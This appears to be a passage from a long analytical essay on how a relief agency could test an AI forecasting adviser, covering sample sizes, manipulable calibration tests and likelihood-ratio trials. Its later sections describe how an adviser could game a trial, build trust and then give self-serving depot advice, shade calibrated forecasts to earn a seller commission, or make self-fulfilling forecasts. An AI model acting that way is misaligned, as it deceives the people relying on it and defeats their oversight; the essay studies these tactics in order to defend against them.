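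The effective number of forecasts corrects for this. Suppose the staff ask m questions about the same subject, and the adviser's advantages on any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average advantage is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent questions. Dividing the number of questions by that factor gives the effective number:

effective number = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

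If the staff ask 40 questions in four groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 40 questions count as about 11. Adding more questions to the same groups hardly helps, because each group can never count as more than 1/ρ questions. Four hundred questions in four groups of 100 would count as only 13. Spreading the original 40 over 20 subjects, with two questions on each, would make them count as about 31.

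A list of 40 questions about roads, trade, transport and where families go could therefore provide about as much evidence as 11 well-chosen questions on unrelated subjects, or even less if the weather affects all four topics. The staff probably can't measure these correlations in three weeks. They could look for them in old records, for instance by checking whether maize prices rose in years when the road closed, or count how many separate causes could make the adviser right or wrong.

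Multiplying likelihood ratios without this correction can produce far too much confidence. Suppose eight of the ten events in each of the four groups happen, and the adviser gave each event 80% while the baseline gave each 50%. Treating all 40 events as independent gives odds of about 2,200 to 1. Dividing the logarithm of that ratio by 3.7 gives about 8 to 1, which is rough but more believable.

In a more cautious method, the staff average the ratios within each group and multiply only the four averages. Henzi and Ziegel mention that the average of several such ratios keeps the same protection against false approval. Each group's average is 1.36, so the total is about 3.4 to 1. The protection holds however closely the questions within a group are related, provided the groups are independent of each other.

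The staff could also update the baseline as answers arrive. Once the road has closed, anyone would raise their estimate of the chance that hauliers will refuse to come, so the adviser should get no credit for doing the same. Choe and Ramdas allow both forecasters to use all earlier outcomes before each new forecast. To apply this, a relief agency would ask the questions in weekly batches and record a new baseline with each batch.

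### Forecasts that are nearly certain

Some of the adviser's most important forecasts may be that a failure is very unlikely. For example, it might say that each delivery has a 99% chance of getting through. Even if the next 30 deliveries all arrive, the true failure rate could still be far higher than 1%.

If the failure rate is f, the chance of n independent successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives f close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 30 deliveries without a failure, the agency can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 10%. To lower that limit to 1%, it would need 300 such deliveries. A single failure among the first 30 would raise the limit to about 15%.

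Comparing the adviser with a baseline takes many forecasts when both are nearly certain. If the adviser gives each delivery a 99% chance of success and the baseline gives it 97%, 30 successes favour the adviser by less than 2 to 1, and it would take 147 in a row to reach 20 to 1. Deliveries on the same road in the same week aren't independent, so they provide less evidence than these figures suggest. A three-week trial can't confirm that a serious failure is very rare, but at best it can reveal that the adviser is badly wrong about how rare it is.

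### How this compares with published tests

Researchers usually test AI forecasters on many more than 44 resolved forecasts, mainly because they compare them with better baselines or try to distinguish between forecasters who are nearly equal.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a contest that measures AI systems against the market price. Their power analysis uses the variance formula above and assumes events close to 50% and forecasts that differ from the price by 15 percentage points. Under those assumptions, detecting an average Brier advantage of 0.02 requires about 350 questions, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 requires about 1,400. They recommend at least 140 resolved predictions before drawing conclusions about which system is better.

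They also calculate that detecting an advantage of 0.05 would take only 56 questions, which is probably too few. They keep the difference from the market price at 15 points, but a forecaster who is exactly right would then have an advantage of only 0.0225. To have an advantage of 0.05, it would have to differ from the market by about 22 points, which adds noise. The fixed-sample formula then gives about 124 questions.

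A Metaculus simulation suggests that small samples are even less reliable. It compared a perfect forecaster, whose forecasts always matched the true probability, with forecasters whose probabilities contained random errors. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the perfect forecaster was significantly better less than half the time. With 50 questions, the worst of the flawed forecasters had a better average score than the perfect one in about 8% of the simulated contests. A forecaster with half as much random error, whose forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, beat the perfect one in about 24%.

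These results are discouraging for anyone choosing between two good forecasters. The relief agency's task is easier if it compares the adviser with a baseline that uses little information about the district, but just as hard if it compares the adviser with the local driver.

ForecastBench requires a minimum period as well as a minimum number of resolved questions. A system appears on the preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its questions about public statistics have resolved, which the Forecasting Research Institute says usually takes around ten days. It joins the main leaderboard only after 50 days. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report that they found a reliable estimate needs about 50 days of predictions.

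Even then, the rankings aren't settled. In the institute's analysis of market questions, as summarised by Dominus, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter remained in it after 50 days. The waiting period is still a useful precedent for the agency, because hundreds of questions that resolve in the same ten days may share the same news and market movements, and so give less information than the same number of independent questions. Good Judgment says that the ForecastBench questions resolved by April 2026 were mostly those with the shortest horizons.

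*Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* reports that Metaculus gave its bots over 300 questions to make differences between them easier to detect, but had its professionals answer only 100. Even much larger samples can leave some systems too close to separate. FutureSearch compared nine AI agents on the same 1,430 questions and still could not tell which agent was better in 14 of the 36 pairs.

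### Better than the baseline or good enough to use

Beating the baseline shows that the adviser's forecasts contain useful information, but not that they are accurate enough for a particular decision. Suppose stranded supplies would cost the agency four times what it would save by using the town depot. The town is then the better choice only if the road has less than a 20% chance of closing in August. A ten-point error doesn't change the decision if the adviser forecasts 5% when the true chance is 15%, but it sends the supplies to the wrong place if the adviser forecasts 15% when the true chance is 25%. An adviser making either error would still easily beat a baseline of 50%.

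Showing that an adviser puts a risk on the right side of a threshold can take far more evidence than showing that it beats a baseline. Suppose the adviser correctly gives each of a series of independent road closures a 15% chance. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the staff would need about 26 questions to show that its forecasts are better than a baseline of 50%, but about 370 to show that the closures happen less than 20% of the time.

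Medical researchers face this problem when they test whether a model that predicts patients' risks will work in a new group. In *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model with a binary outcome* (2021), Riley and colleagues base the sample size on how precisely researchers need to measure the model's performance. For a model predicting mechanical heart valve failure, which affected about 1.8% of patients, they calculated that a study would need at least 9,835 patients, about 177 of whom would have a valve failure. The number was that large mainly because measuring calibration precisely required it. Judging whether the model would improve decisions at a risk threshold of 8% required 6,443 patients.

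The agency can test calibration without a baseline. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, developed tests that remain valid even if testing stops early, and tried them on weather forecasts. Such a test can show that an adviser is miscalibrated. But if it detects no miscalibration after 20 forecasts, the most likely reason may be that 20 are too few to reveal anything but a gross error.

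If the agency would accept an adviser that merely matches the local driver, the staff need only show that the adviser isn't much worse. They should decide in advance how much worse is acceptable.

The relief agency won't get 370 independent answers before 1 July, but it can change the decision so that it needs fewer. If it keeps part of the stock on trucks outside the town, a closed road might cost it only one and a half times what it saves when the road stays open, instead of four times. The town would then be worth using as long as the chance of a closure was below 40%. If the true chance is 15%, about 20 independent answers would be enough to show that it is below 40%.

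## Can an adviser that does not understand the setting pass anyway?

It can if the staff use the wrong test. Since the 1990s, economists and statisticians have studied whether a forecaster with no relevant knowledge could pass a test meant for experts. They have found that many natural tests are manipulable, meaning that such a forecaster can be confident of passing them by choosing its forecasts strategically.

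An AI adviser can exploit the test without intending to cheat. If developers keep adjusting a system and retain whichever version scores best, they may end up with one that does this. Paleka and colleagues point out that trying to improve a benchmark score can be enough to produce this result.

### Passing a calibration test without any knowledge

Suppose it rains in the district every second day. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated over any even number of days, because it rains on half of them. So is a forecaster who says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day. Both get the same result on a calibration test, even though the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has a score of 0.

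Always forecasting a 50% chance of rain passes a calibration test only because it rains on half the days. In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can pass in the long run on any sequence of wet and dry days by choosing its forecasts partly at random.

The randomness matters because an opponent who controls the weather, and can work out each forecast in advance, can make the forecaster badly miscalibrated. The opponent sends rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps the day dry otherwise, so it rains on every day with a low forecast and on no day with a high one. The opponent can't do this if the forecaster settles each forecast by a random draw at the last moment.

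One version of the method uses the forecaster's past errors. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days when the forecaster said 40%, and on less than 50% of the days when it said 50%. If the next day is wet, a forecast of 40% would increase the error at 40%, while a forecast of 50% would reduce the error at 50%. A dry day would do the opposite. The forecaster can choose between the two at random, in proportions that make the expected increase and the expected decrease in error almost cancel out, whether or not it rains.

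This method needs each day's outcome before the next forecast, so an adviser could use it if it answers new questions every day, but not if it seals all its answers on 1 June. That possibility is one more reason not to approve an adviser on calibration alone.

### The general theorem

Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem goes far beyond calibration, and *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) restates and extends his theorem. If a test ends after a fixed number of outcomes, and an informed expert is likely to pass it whatever process generates those outcomes, then a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it with almost the same probability, whatever the outcomes are.

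The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the process. Suppose an informed expert passes the test at least 95% of the time.

1. Let the opponent choose first and reveal the choice. The opponent may use chance, for example by tossing a coin to decide between a wet June and a dry one, but the result is still a process with definite probabilities.
2. The forecaster can report those probabilities. It is then an informed expert, so it passes at least 95% of the time.
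3. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss and both can randomise, the minimax theorem says that a player gains nothing from seeing the other's strategy first. The forecaster must therefore have some random way of choosing forecasts that passes about 95% of the time without knowing the opponent's choice.
4. The opponent could have chosen any fixed sequence of outcomes, so this random strategy works on all of them.

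Rock-paper-scissors works the same way. If you knew how often your opponent would play each move, you could always find a reply that at least breaks even on average. You can also break even on average without knowing anything about your opponent, by choosing each move with probability one third.

Sandroni and Shmaya stress that the theorem proves such a strategy exists without showing how to build it, and the strategy may be very complicated. But the staff would learn little from a test they know an ignorant forecaster could pass.

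### Ways out of the theorem

One way to stop an uninformed adviser from passing is to drop the fixed end date and ask for much more than a list of forecasts. In 2006, Dekel and Feinberg considered a tester who demands a complete theory in advance, with probabilities for what would follow every possible history, including histories that never happen. The tester then watches an endless sequence of outcomes. They proved that some test of this kind passes informed experts and can't be manipulated.

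Their proof relies on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute. The proof also doesn't give a usable test. In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) remark that no researcher could work out the test's verdict even if someone forecast 50% for every period and the outcomes followed a simple repeating pattern.

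Olszewski and Sandroni built an explicit test without that assumption. For each theory, the test rejects certain sequences of outcomes to which the theory gives almost no probability, so an informed expert is very unlikely to fail. But the rejected sequences are spread so widely that anyone who picks theories at random is certain to fail on some sequences. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an uninformed expert would probably fail, or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth. They also prove that requiring the whole theory doesn't help if the tester must approve a forecaster after finitely many outcomes, as the relief agency must before 1 July.

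Another approach is to rule out some processes beforehand. Suppose engineers are sure that the bridge road has the same chance of closing every day, independently of other days, and that this chance is one of ten values: 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If the forecaster must name one value at the start, a random guess is right one time in ten, and a wrong guess will become clear after enough days of records. But the test may reject a forecaster who is right if the engineers are wrong.

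Some restrictions don't help. Sandroni and Shmaya show that if the rules also let forecasters be uncertain between the ten values, any finite test that informed experts are likely to pass becomes manipulable again. Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, explains which restrictions work. An observer who is unsure which permitted process is the true one can assign each a probability and average over them. Testing is possible if, for some choice of probabilities, that average is very different from every permitted process.

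The staff could also compare several forecasters. If one gives a 40% chance of rain and another gives 70% on the same set of days, at least one must be wrong, because it can't rain on both 40% and 70% of those days. Feinberg and Stewart used this idea to build a test that checks how often events happen for each combination of forecasts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein instead compared two forecasters by their likelihood ratio. They showed that if one forecaster knows the true process, the test will probably identify that forecaster unless the other's forecasts are nearly the same.

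Comparing forecasters is less useful if none of them is informed. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) describes a case where rain depends on a fair coin, and one forecaster always says 60% while another always says 10%. A good comparison should favour the first, who is closer to the true 50%, although both are wrong. Similarly, if the adviser beats the local driver, the agency learns which of them to prefer but not whether either deserves much trust.

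Recommendations are harder to compare than forecasts because nobody sees what the rejected option would have led to. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) studies a decision-maker and a rival adviser who each care only about looking better informed than the other. A test based on average scores can identify the better-informed one if they choose at the same time, but generally not if one sees the other's choice first. Even when the test works, it gives the decision-maker a reason to choose badly. With two options, no such test can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half of the best achievable benefit, and a coin toss would already achieve half. The agency is therefore better off testing its adviser on forecasts than on a contest over past depot decisions.

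Finally, the agency could offer a contract that only an informed expert would accept. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, propose paying each of two experts the amount by which its Brier score beats the other's, plus a small bonus. An informed expert expects to gain from this, but an uninformed one who always assumes the worst will refuse, because the rival might know the truth. However, a more optimistic uninformed expert might accept, and two uninformed experts who agree to give the same forecasts would both collect the bonus.

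Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, prove that if experts can't learn anything after signing, every charlatan will accept any contract that all experts would accept. Their solution relies on experts who know how to find things out. One of their examples has two possible outcomes and a pilot study that gives some information about which is more likely. To use invented sums, suppose the contract pays 45 shillings, asks the forecaster to name the less likely outcome, and charges 100 shillings if that outcome happens. A charlatan who thinks the outcomes equally likely expects to lose 5 shillings. An expert with the same initial belief can spend 5 shillings on the study, which cuts the chance of paying the penalty from 50% to 37.5%, and so expects to gain 2.5 shillings.

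A charlatan who is confident that one outcome is unlikely would still sign the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to every expert is also acceptable to charlatans with certain beliefs. Such contracts also rely on penalizing the forecaster for failure. An AI adviser doesn't pay penalties, but the company that sells it could agree to refund the agency's fee if the adviser scores poorly.

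### Does the theorem apply to a forecast trial?

Sandroni's theorem covers tests that an informed expert is likely to pass whatever the true process is. A forecast trial that requires an improvement over a baseline isn't such a test. Suppose the staff approve the adviser only if its likelihood ratio against the baseline reaches 20 to 1, and the baseline's probabilities are exactly right. An adviser that knows and reports the true probabilities will match the baseline, so its ratio will stay at 1 and it won't pass.

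So the theorem doesn't prove that an ignorant adviser can pass the trial, but an example from Pomatto shows that it might. In his example, a forecaster passes if the observed outcomes were more probable under its forecasts than under the baseline, by any margin. This test also fails a truthful expert when the baseline is right, but a forecaster who knows nothing can almost always pass it.

Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. The forecaster picks one combination at random, declares it impossible, and shares its probability among the other 1,023. Each of those is then slightly more probable under the forecast than under the baseline. The forecaster fails only if the combination it ruled out occurs, so it passes at least 99.9% of the time.

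The agency's adviser gives one probability per question, so it can't use this trick, but it could use a simpler one. In the ten-question trial, it could copy the baseline on nine questions and say 19% instead of 20% for the bank closing. If 20% is the correct probability, the adviser will beat the baseline's average Brier score 80% of the time. The agency's comparison of 0.22 with 0.27 had no minimum margin, so even this small improvement would have counted as a win.

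Requiring a ratio of 20 to 1 defeats both tricks. By Ville's inequality, no set of forecasts has more than a 5% chance of reaching that ratio if the baseline is right. Choosing at random between sets of forecasts doesn't help, because the average of chances that are each at most 5% is also at most 5%.

Pomatto proves that, for a given number of outcomes and a given risk of failing an informed expert, some likelihood-ratio test is at least as hard to manipulate as any other test, which supports using likelihood ratios here. His version compares the forecaster's predictions with a baseline, the forecasts of the uncertain observer described above.

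In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, Stewart (2009) compares the expert's forecasts with the tester's own, which the tester updates after each outcome. To pass, the expert must end up more accurate than the tester and keep disagreeing with the tester. Without the second requirement, a forecaster could make risky forecasts until it was slightly ahead and then copy the tester forever. Stewart proves that, given the tester's beliefs about which processes are likely, a forecaster who knows nothing more than the tester is practically certain to fail in the long run. A true expert fails only if the tester's forecasts quickly approach the truth without help, and in that case the tester may not need an expert.

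That is reassuring over an endless sequence, but many more sound advisers will fail a three-week trial. Suppose an adviser correctly gives an 80% chance to each of ten independent events, and the baseline gives each 50%. To finish at 20 to 1 or better, the adviser needs at least nine of the events to happen, and the chance of that is only 38%. An adviser that agrees with the baseline about June cannot pass a June trial, even if it understands August perfectly, so a ratio that stays near 1 is inconclusive.

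The 5% limit also depends on the baseline being right. If the staff use a ten-year average even though everyone in town knows the bridge was rebuilt last winter, an adviser could pass just by knowing about the rebuilding.

### Everyday ways to game a trial

An adviser that does not understand the setting can also pass without advanced mathematics, for example by copying published forecasts. Researchers have seen AI systems do this, including GPT-4.5 when ForecastBench put market prices in its prompts. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a system improves on the human forecasts, which makes it safe to show the system those forecasts. The relief agency can likewise use the figures in any published rainfall outlook or food price bulletin as a baseline and measure how much the adviser improves on them.

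AI systems can also pick up clues to the answer from the question itself. Paleka and colleagues examined a set of questions that an AI had written from news reports after the events. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would ask this unless it had happened, so the answer is probably yes. The researchers trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions without giving it any news to read. It chose the right answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

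Writing the questions before the events removes the worst of these clues, but some patterns may remain. If the staff ask mostly about disasters they fear, an adviser can do well by always giving low probabilities. The staff can guard against this by wording some questions so that "yes" is the reassuring answer and by including ordinary events they expect to happen.

Staying near base rates, as Metaculus tells its bots to do, earns nothing in a trial where the baseline already contains those rates.

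Other tactics seem to be only hypothetical so far. An adviser that helps to write the questions could propose easy ones. If the agency added ten events that both the adviser and the baseline put at 2%, and none of them happened, the adviser's average Brier score would improve from 0.22 to 0.11. The likelihood ratio wouldn't change, because both gave those events the same probability. This makes the likelihood ratio a better guide than the average score when the list includes easy questions. People rather than the adviser should also have the final say on the list.

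Withdrawing bad forecasts would be even more effective. Without the three worst, on the bridge, the maize and the hauliers, the adviser's average would be 0.04. A salesperson or an enthusiastic member of staff may be more tempted to withdraw forecasts than the adviser itself. Keeping the answers in a single sealed file prevents this.

### Keeping the luckiest of many advisers

Suppose the agency tries 20 advisers that know nothing about the district. For each of ten questions, each adviser says 80% or 20% at random, and the baseline is 50%. Each adviser has a 17% chance of getting a better Brier score than the baseline, but there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 20 will. A threshold of 20 to 1 helps, since an adviser must lean the right way on at least nine of the ten questions to reach it. There is still a 19% chance that at least one of the 20 reaches it, and a 66% chance with 100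 advisers.

This kind of selection happens when someone chooses a system from the top of a long leaderboard, or when a developer tests many versions and releases the best. Paleka and colleagues warn that people are then likely to overestimate the top performer's ability. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) reports a similar effect in simulated tournaments of about 100 questions. When many contestants of varying ability compete, including some very accurate ones, the winner is often not among the most accurate, even though a more accurate forecaster will probably beat a less accurate one in a direct comparison. There are so many less accurate contestants that one of them is likely to be lucky enough to win.

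To correct for this, the agency can multiply its threshold by the number of advisers it tried. With 20 advisers, the threshold would be 400 to 1, which keeps the chance of approving any ignorant one at or below 5% if the baseline is right. Ten questions can't reach that threshold when the forecasts are all 80% or 20%, because even a perfect result gives only 110 to 1. Giving the winner a second list of questions and counting only the new answers would be more practical. For either remedy, the agency needs to know how many versions the seller tried on the same questions.

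### Staking everything on one hidden cause

A forecaster can also turn one lucky guess into many correct forecasts. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that in September 2024 had to forecast political and economic events for 2025, many of which depended on who would win the American presidential election. An honest forecaster would estimate how likely each event was under each winner, then average the two estimates, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. A forecaster aiming only to rank first would do better to pick one winner and treat the victory as certain. If the guess was right, its forecasts would score very well, and if it was wrong, the forecaster would have had little chance of ranking first with honest forecasts anyway.

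They illustrate this with coins. A hidden fair coin decides whether a long series of other coins will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Before anyone sees a result, the honest forecast for each toss is 50%, which gives an average logarithmic score of 0.69 (lower is better). A gambler who always gives heads a two-thirds chance scores 0.64 on average if the hidden coin favours heads and 0.87 if it favours tails. The gambler's overall average, about 0.75, is worse than the honest forecaster's, but in a long contest the gambler will probably beat the honest forecaster half the time. If another gambler bets on tails, the honest forecaster will almost never come first.

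In the district, the hidden coin could be whether June is unusually wet. Suppose the agency asks 40 questions about closed roads, late trucks and rising prices, and each event has a two-thirds chance in a wet June and a one-third chance in a dry one. The baseline for each question is 50%. An adviser that assumes a wet June will reach 20 to 1 about one time in five, and with 200 such questions it will do so nearly half the time. This doesn't contradict the 5% limit, because the baseline gives the correct chance for each event but wrongly treats the events as independent.

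The staff can solve this problem by updating the baseline as answers arrive. If the baseline starts with equal weight on a wet June and a dry one, it assigns any set of outcomes at least half the probability that the gambling adviser does, so the adviser's ratio can never exceed 2 to 1. The same limit applies to an adviser that knew June would be wet, which is fair because that adviser would have made only one successful prediction about an event with even odds.

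People do gamble like this in forecasting contests. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who tried to maximise the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) explains that contests that reward only the highest scorers can encourage people to take big risks and misreport their beliefs. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) finds that this can happen even in large contests, although forecasters remain roughly truthful under some conditions. If the agency is choosing between several companies' advisers, it should therefore set a pass mark for each instead of hiring the top scorer.

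It is unclear whether AI systems bet in this way. Paleka and colleagues note that current models may be too inconsistent to follow one assumption through a long list of questions. But an adviser could also get the same result unintentionally, if it was overconfident about what June would be like.

One recommendation is to test forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new forecasting date, so that one lucky guess can't decide every result. The relief agency can't do this because it has only one June before it signs its leases. But it can ask the adviser how likely a wet June is, and then ask for each forecast twice, once assuming a wet June and once assuming a dry one. If the adviser says that a wet June is no more likely than a dry one but its main forecasts nearly all match the wet version, the staff will know before any outcome is known that those forecasts assume a wet June.

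## Can an adviser that understands the setting use the trial to mislead?

An adviser that knows the district well can answer every June question honestly and still mislead the agency with bad advice about the depots. The honest answers may even help it mislead, because the agency follows the bad advice out of the trust they earned.

An AI system can behave like this without human greed. The company that sells the adviser might take a commission from the owner of the town depot, and the adviser might have learned through its training to favor that owner in its recommendations. Training can also give a system aims that nobody intended. Most of the examples here use a seller's profit because a commission is easier to quantify.

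### Earning trust and then spending it

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an informant whose motives are uncertain. The informant can demonstrate reliability only through its actions, so even a disloyal one has reason to give accurate information while the stakes are low. It then uses the trust it has earned to mislead when a large enough decision comes along.

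Suppose the adviser acts in the seller's interest, and the agency's future business is worth 20,000 shillings to the seller (an invented figure). The seller loses that business if the staff catch the adviser lying, so lying pays when the immediate gain is larger than 20,000 shillings multiplied by the chance that the staff find out.

A false forecast about the bridge road might be worth 1,000 shillings to the seller, because it makes the town look slightly safer. The staff will check the forecast against the roads office's log, so suppose they have a 50% chance of noticing the lie. It would cost 10,000 shillings on average, more than it would bring in, so the adviser tells the truth. A false recommendation to lease the town depot for a year might bring in 15,000 shillings of commission. The staff will never see how a depot in the hill village would have done, so suppose their chance of noticing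 is only 30%. The adviser tells this lie because its average cost, 6,000 shillings, is less than the commission.

A forecast trial thus tests the adviser on statements it has little to gain from falsifying. If a loyal adviser and a disloyal one both understand the district, they will give the same forecasts in June, so the trial can't tell them apart, however many questions it includes.

Passing the trial can raise the chance that an adviser is knowledgeable but disloyal. Suppose the agency is 70% confident that the adviser understands the district, and thinks that one in 20 advisers that understand it is disloyal. The chance that the adviser is both knowledgeable and disloyal is then 3.5%. If the trial's results are 20 times as likely from an adviser that understands the district as from one that doesn't, the agency's confidence that the adviser understands it rises to about 98%, and the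 3.5% chance rises to 4.9%.

Smaller decisions give the adviser less reason to lie. If the agency leases the depot one month at a time, each decision is worth only 1,250 shillings in commission. With the same 30% chance of discovery, a lie still costs the adviser 6,000 shillings on average, so it earns more by being honest as long as most of the business is still to come.

This argument assumes that the seller values the repeat business for its own sake. An adviser that wants trust only to exploit it later gains less by waiting when every decision is small, so it may start lying at once. The monthly lease would still limit the damage. If the staff have a 30% chance of noticing each month, the lies will last a little over three months on average and earn the seller about 4,000 shillings instead of 15,000.

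Sobel's theory also explains why long relationships can work without binding contracts, since an informant who expects years of future business has more to lose by misleading a client. That protection may be weaker with AI. A model that its developer plans to replace soon may have little reason to protect its reputation. And if hundreds of agencies use the same model, it could mislead all of them before any could warn the others.

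### Vague forecasts that stay calibrated

A disloyal adviser can mislead during the trial itself by skewing its forecasts, and still pass a test of calibration.

In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) study an expert who knows the true chances and a decision-maker who knows nothing about them. The decision-maker believes each new forecast as long as the past ones were well calibrated, and punishes the expert otherwise. Jain and Perchet prove that, for processes with stable long-run statistics, the expert can pass this test with any forecasts that pool the truthful ones. Pooling means giving the same forecast on days with different true chances, where the forecast equals the average of those chances.

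In their example, each day's weather has an 80% chance of matching the day before, so the true chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. If 50 days follow wet days and 50 follow dry ones, it rains on about 40 of the days after wet ones and 10 of the days after dry ones, or about 50 days in 100. The expert could therefore say 50% every day and stay calibrated, just as a forecaster who knows nothing could. But an expert who exaggerates by saying 100% after every wet day and 0% after every dry one fails the test, because the weather sometimes changes.

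A proper score penalizes the expert for withholding information. The expected Brier score is 0.16 for the truthful forecasts and 0.25, which is worse, for the constant forecast of 50%. In Murphy's decomposition, both have zero calibration error, but discrimination falls from 0.09 to zero.

An adviser that always said 50% would be easy to catch, since it would only tie with a baseline of 50%. A cleverer adviser would be vague in only some of its forecasts. Suppose those same true chances apply to closures of the bridge road, and the agency sends a truck whenever the forecast chance of a closure is 40% or less. An honest adviser says 20% on the 50 good days and 80% on the 50 bad ones. The agency sends 50 trucks, and the road is closed for about ten of them.

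If the seller earns money from every trip, the adviser can instead forecast a 40% chance of closure on all 50 good days and on 25 of the bad ones. The road will close on about 30 of those 75 days, or 40%, so the forecasts remain calibrated. But the agency sends 75 trucks, and about 30 of them find the road closed.

The adviser's Brier score for these forecasts is 0.22, which is worse than the 0.16 an honest adviser would have scored but still better than the baseline's 0.25. A proper score therefore penalizes this deception but doesn't prevent it when the adviser only has to beat the baseline. The staff can't detect the penalty because they don't know what an honest adviser would have scored.

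The agency can give the adviser more to lose from shading by relying on it more as its score improves, instead of setting a single pass mark. A short trial with a threshold of 20 to 1 also helps. Against a baseline of 50%, the shaded forecasts would take about 47 questions on average to reach the threshold, about three times as many as the honest ones. A second informed forecaster would be better still. If the local driver says 80% on many of the days when the adviser says 40%, the staff will know which forecasts to look into.

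Ordinary commercial motives could produce this kind of shading. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that knows each day whether the chance of a good market is 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vague ones keep users on the platform longer, as they look for more information. With certain weights on these two motives, the platform's best policy that keeps its forecasts calibrated is to announce 15% or 85%.

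They also consider a decision-maker who ignores calibration and does whatever has worked best, on average, after each type of forecast. The expert uses two forecasts, "low" and "high", honestly for the first half of the game, then swaps them for the second half. The decision-maker's long-run averages change only gradually, so the expert can exploit the old meanings for some time. In their example, the swap raises the expert's average payoff from 2 to about 2.5. The agency can protect itself by scoring each fortnight's forecasts separately, so that good forecasts in June don't hide bad ones in July.

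### Forecasts that change what happens

An adviser can also improve its score by changing the events it forecasts. The proof that honesty gives the best expected Brier score assumed that the adviser's forecast does not affect the true chance of the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring makes this assumption, and quotes an explicit statement of it from 1956.

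The assumption fails if traders in the district hear the adviser's forecast that more families will register in the town than in the hill village. The higher the forecast, the more food the traders bring to the town, which draws more families there. Suppose a 60% forecast would be accurate, and each ten points added to the forecast raises the true chance by five points. The honest forecast of 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24. If the adviser says 100%, the true chance rises to 80% and the expected score improves to 0.20. The adviser therefore gets a better score with a forecast that is 20 points too high, and that forecast also draws more families to the town.

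*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that no strictly proper score avoids this problem. For each one, there are situations in which only one forecast would be accurate, yet a different forecast earns a better expected score. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability that results from making it, unless that forecast is 0% or 100%. In the paper's simulations with five possible outcomes, errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common.

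Several forecasts of the same event can each be self-fulfilling. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the one that leaves the bank safer. Under the example's formula, the AI would score even better by predicting a run with certainty, which would cause one about 95% of the time.

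Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, worry that a system trying to be accurate could push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict. They observe that "highly predictable worlds are not generally good ones", since living people are harder to predict than dead ones. In the district, an empty market would be easier to forecast than a busy one. Hubinger and colleagues don't claim that AI models will generally try to maximise their accuracy, only that some plausibly might.

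Better scores offer limited help. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some proper scores can make the error as small as anyone likes if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. But these scores reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. The researchers compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can keep the error that small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise finds that strictly proper scores fail to deter manipulation, and describes a simple class of scores that does deter it in a model that includes audits.

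An easier remedy for the relief agency is to keep the forecasts from anyone who could act on them. Sealing the file until 21 June mostly achieves this, because traders, hauliers and warehouse managers can't react to forecasts they haven't seen. The person who telephones the hauliers shouldn't know the adviser's forecast either, because someone who expects three acceptances might press harder for the third.

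People can still infer the forecasts from the recommendation. If they hear that the adviser favours the town, they can guess that it expects families to go there, so the agency should keep the recommendation confidential until the trial ends. Hubinger and colleagues see a similar weakness in their own proposal to ask an AI what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. Other AI systems might work out what it would have predicted, and people might act on what those systems say.

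They also suggest asking about past events, because a forecast cannot change them. The clinic's unpublished register of last June's patients would work, provided the adviser knows the questions are about last year.

For questions about this June, the staff can favour events the adviser can't influence, such as the river rising. But the most informative questions tend to be about people, who can respond to a forecast. The staff can still ask those questions, but they have to make sure that the people concerned never learn what the adviser predicted.

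### Forecasts about the agency's own choice

Sealing doesn't work when the agency wants forecasts to help it choose between options. Suppose it asks how likely it is that at least 90% of registered families will receive food throughout August, first if the depot is in the town and then if it is in the hill village. It will choose the site with the higher forecast, and it can score only that forecast because it will never see what would have happened at the other site.

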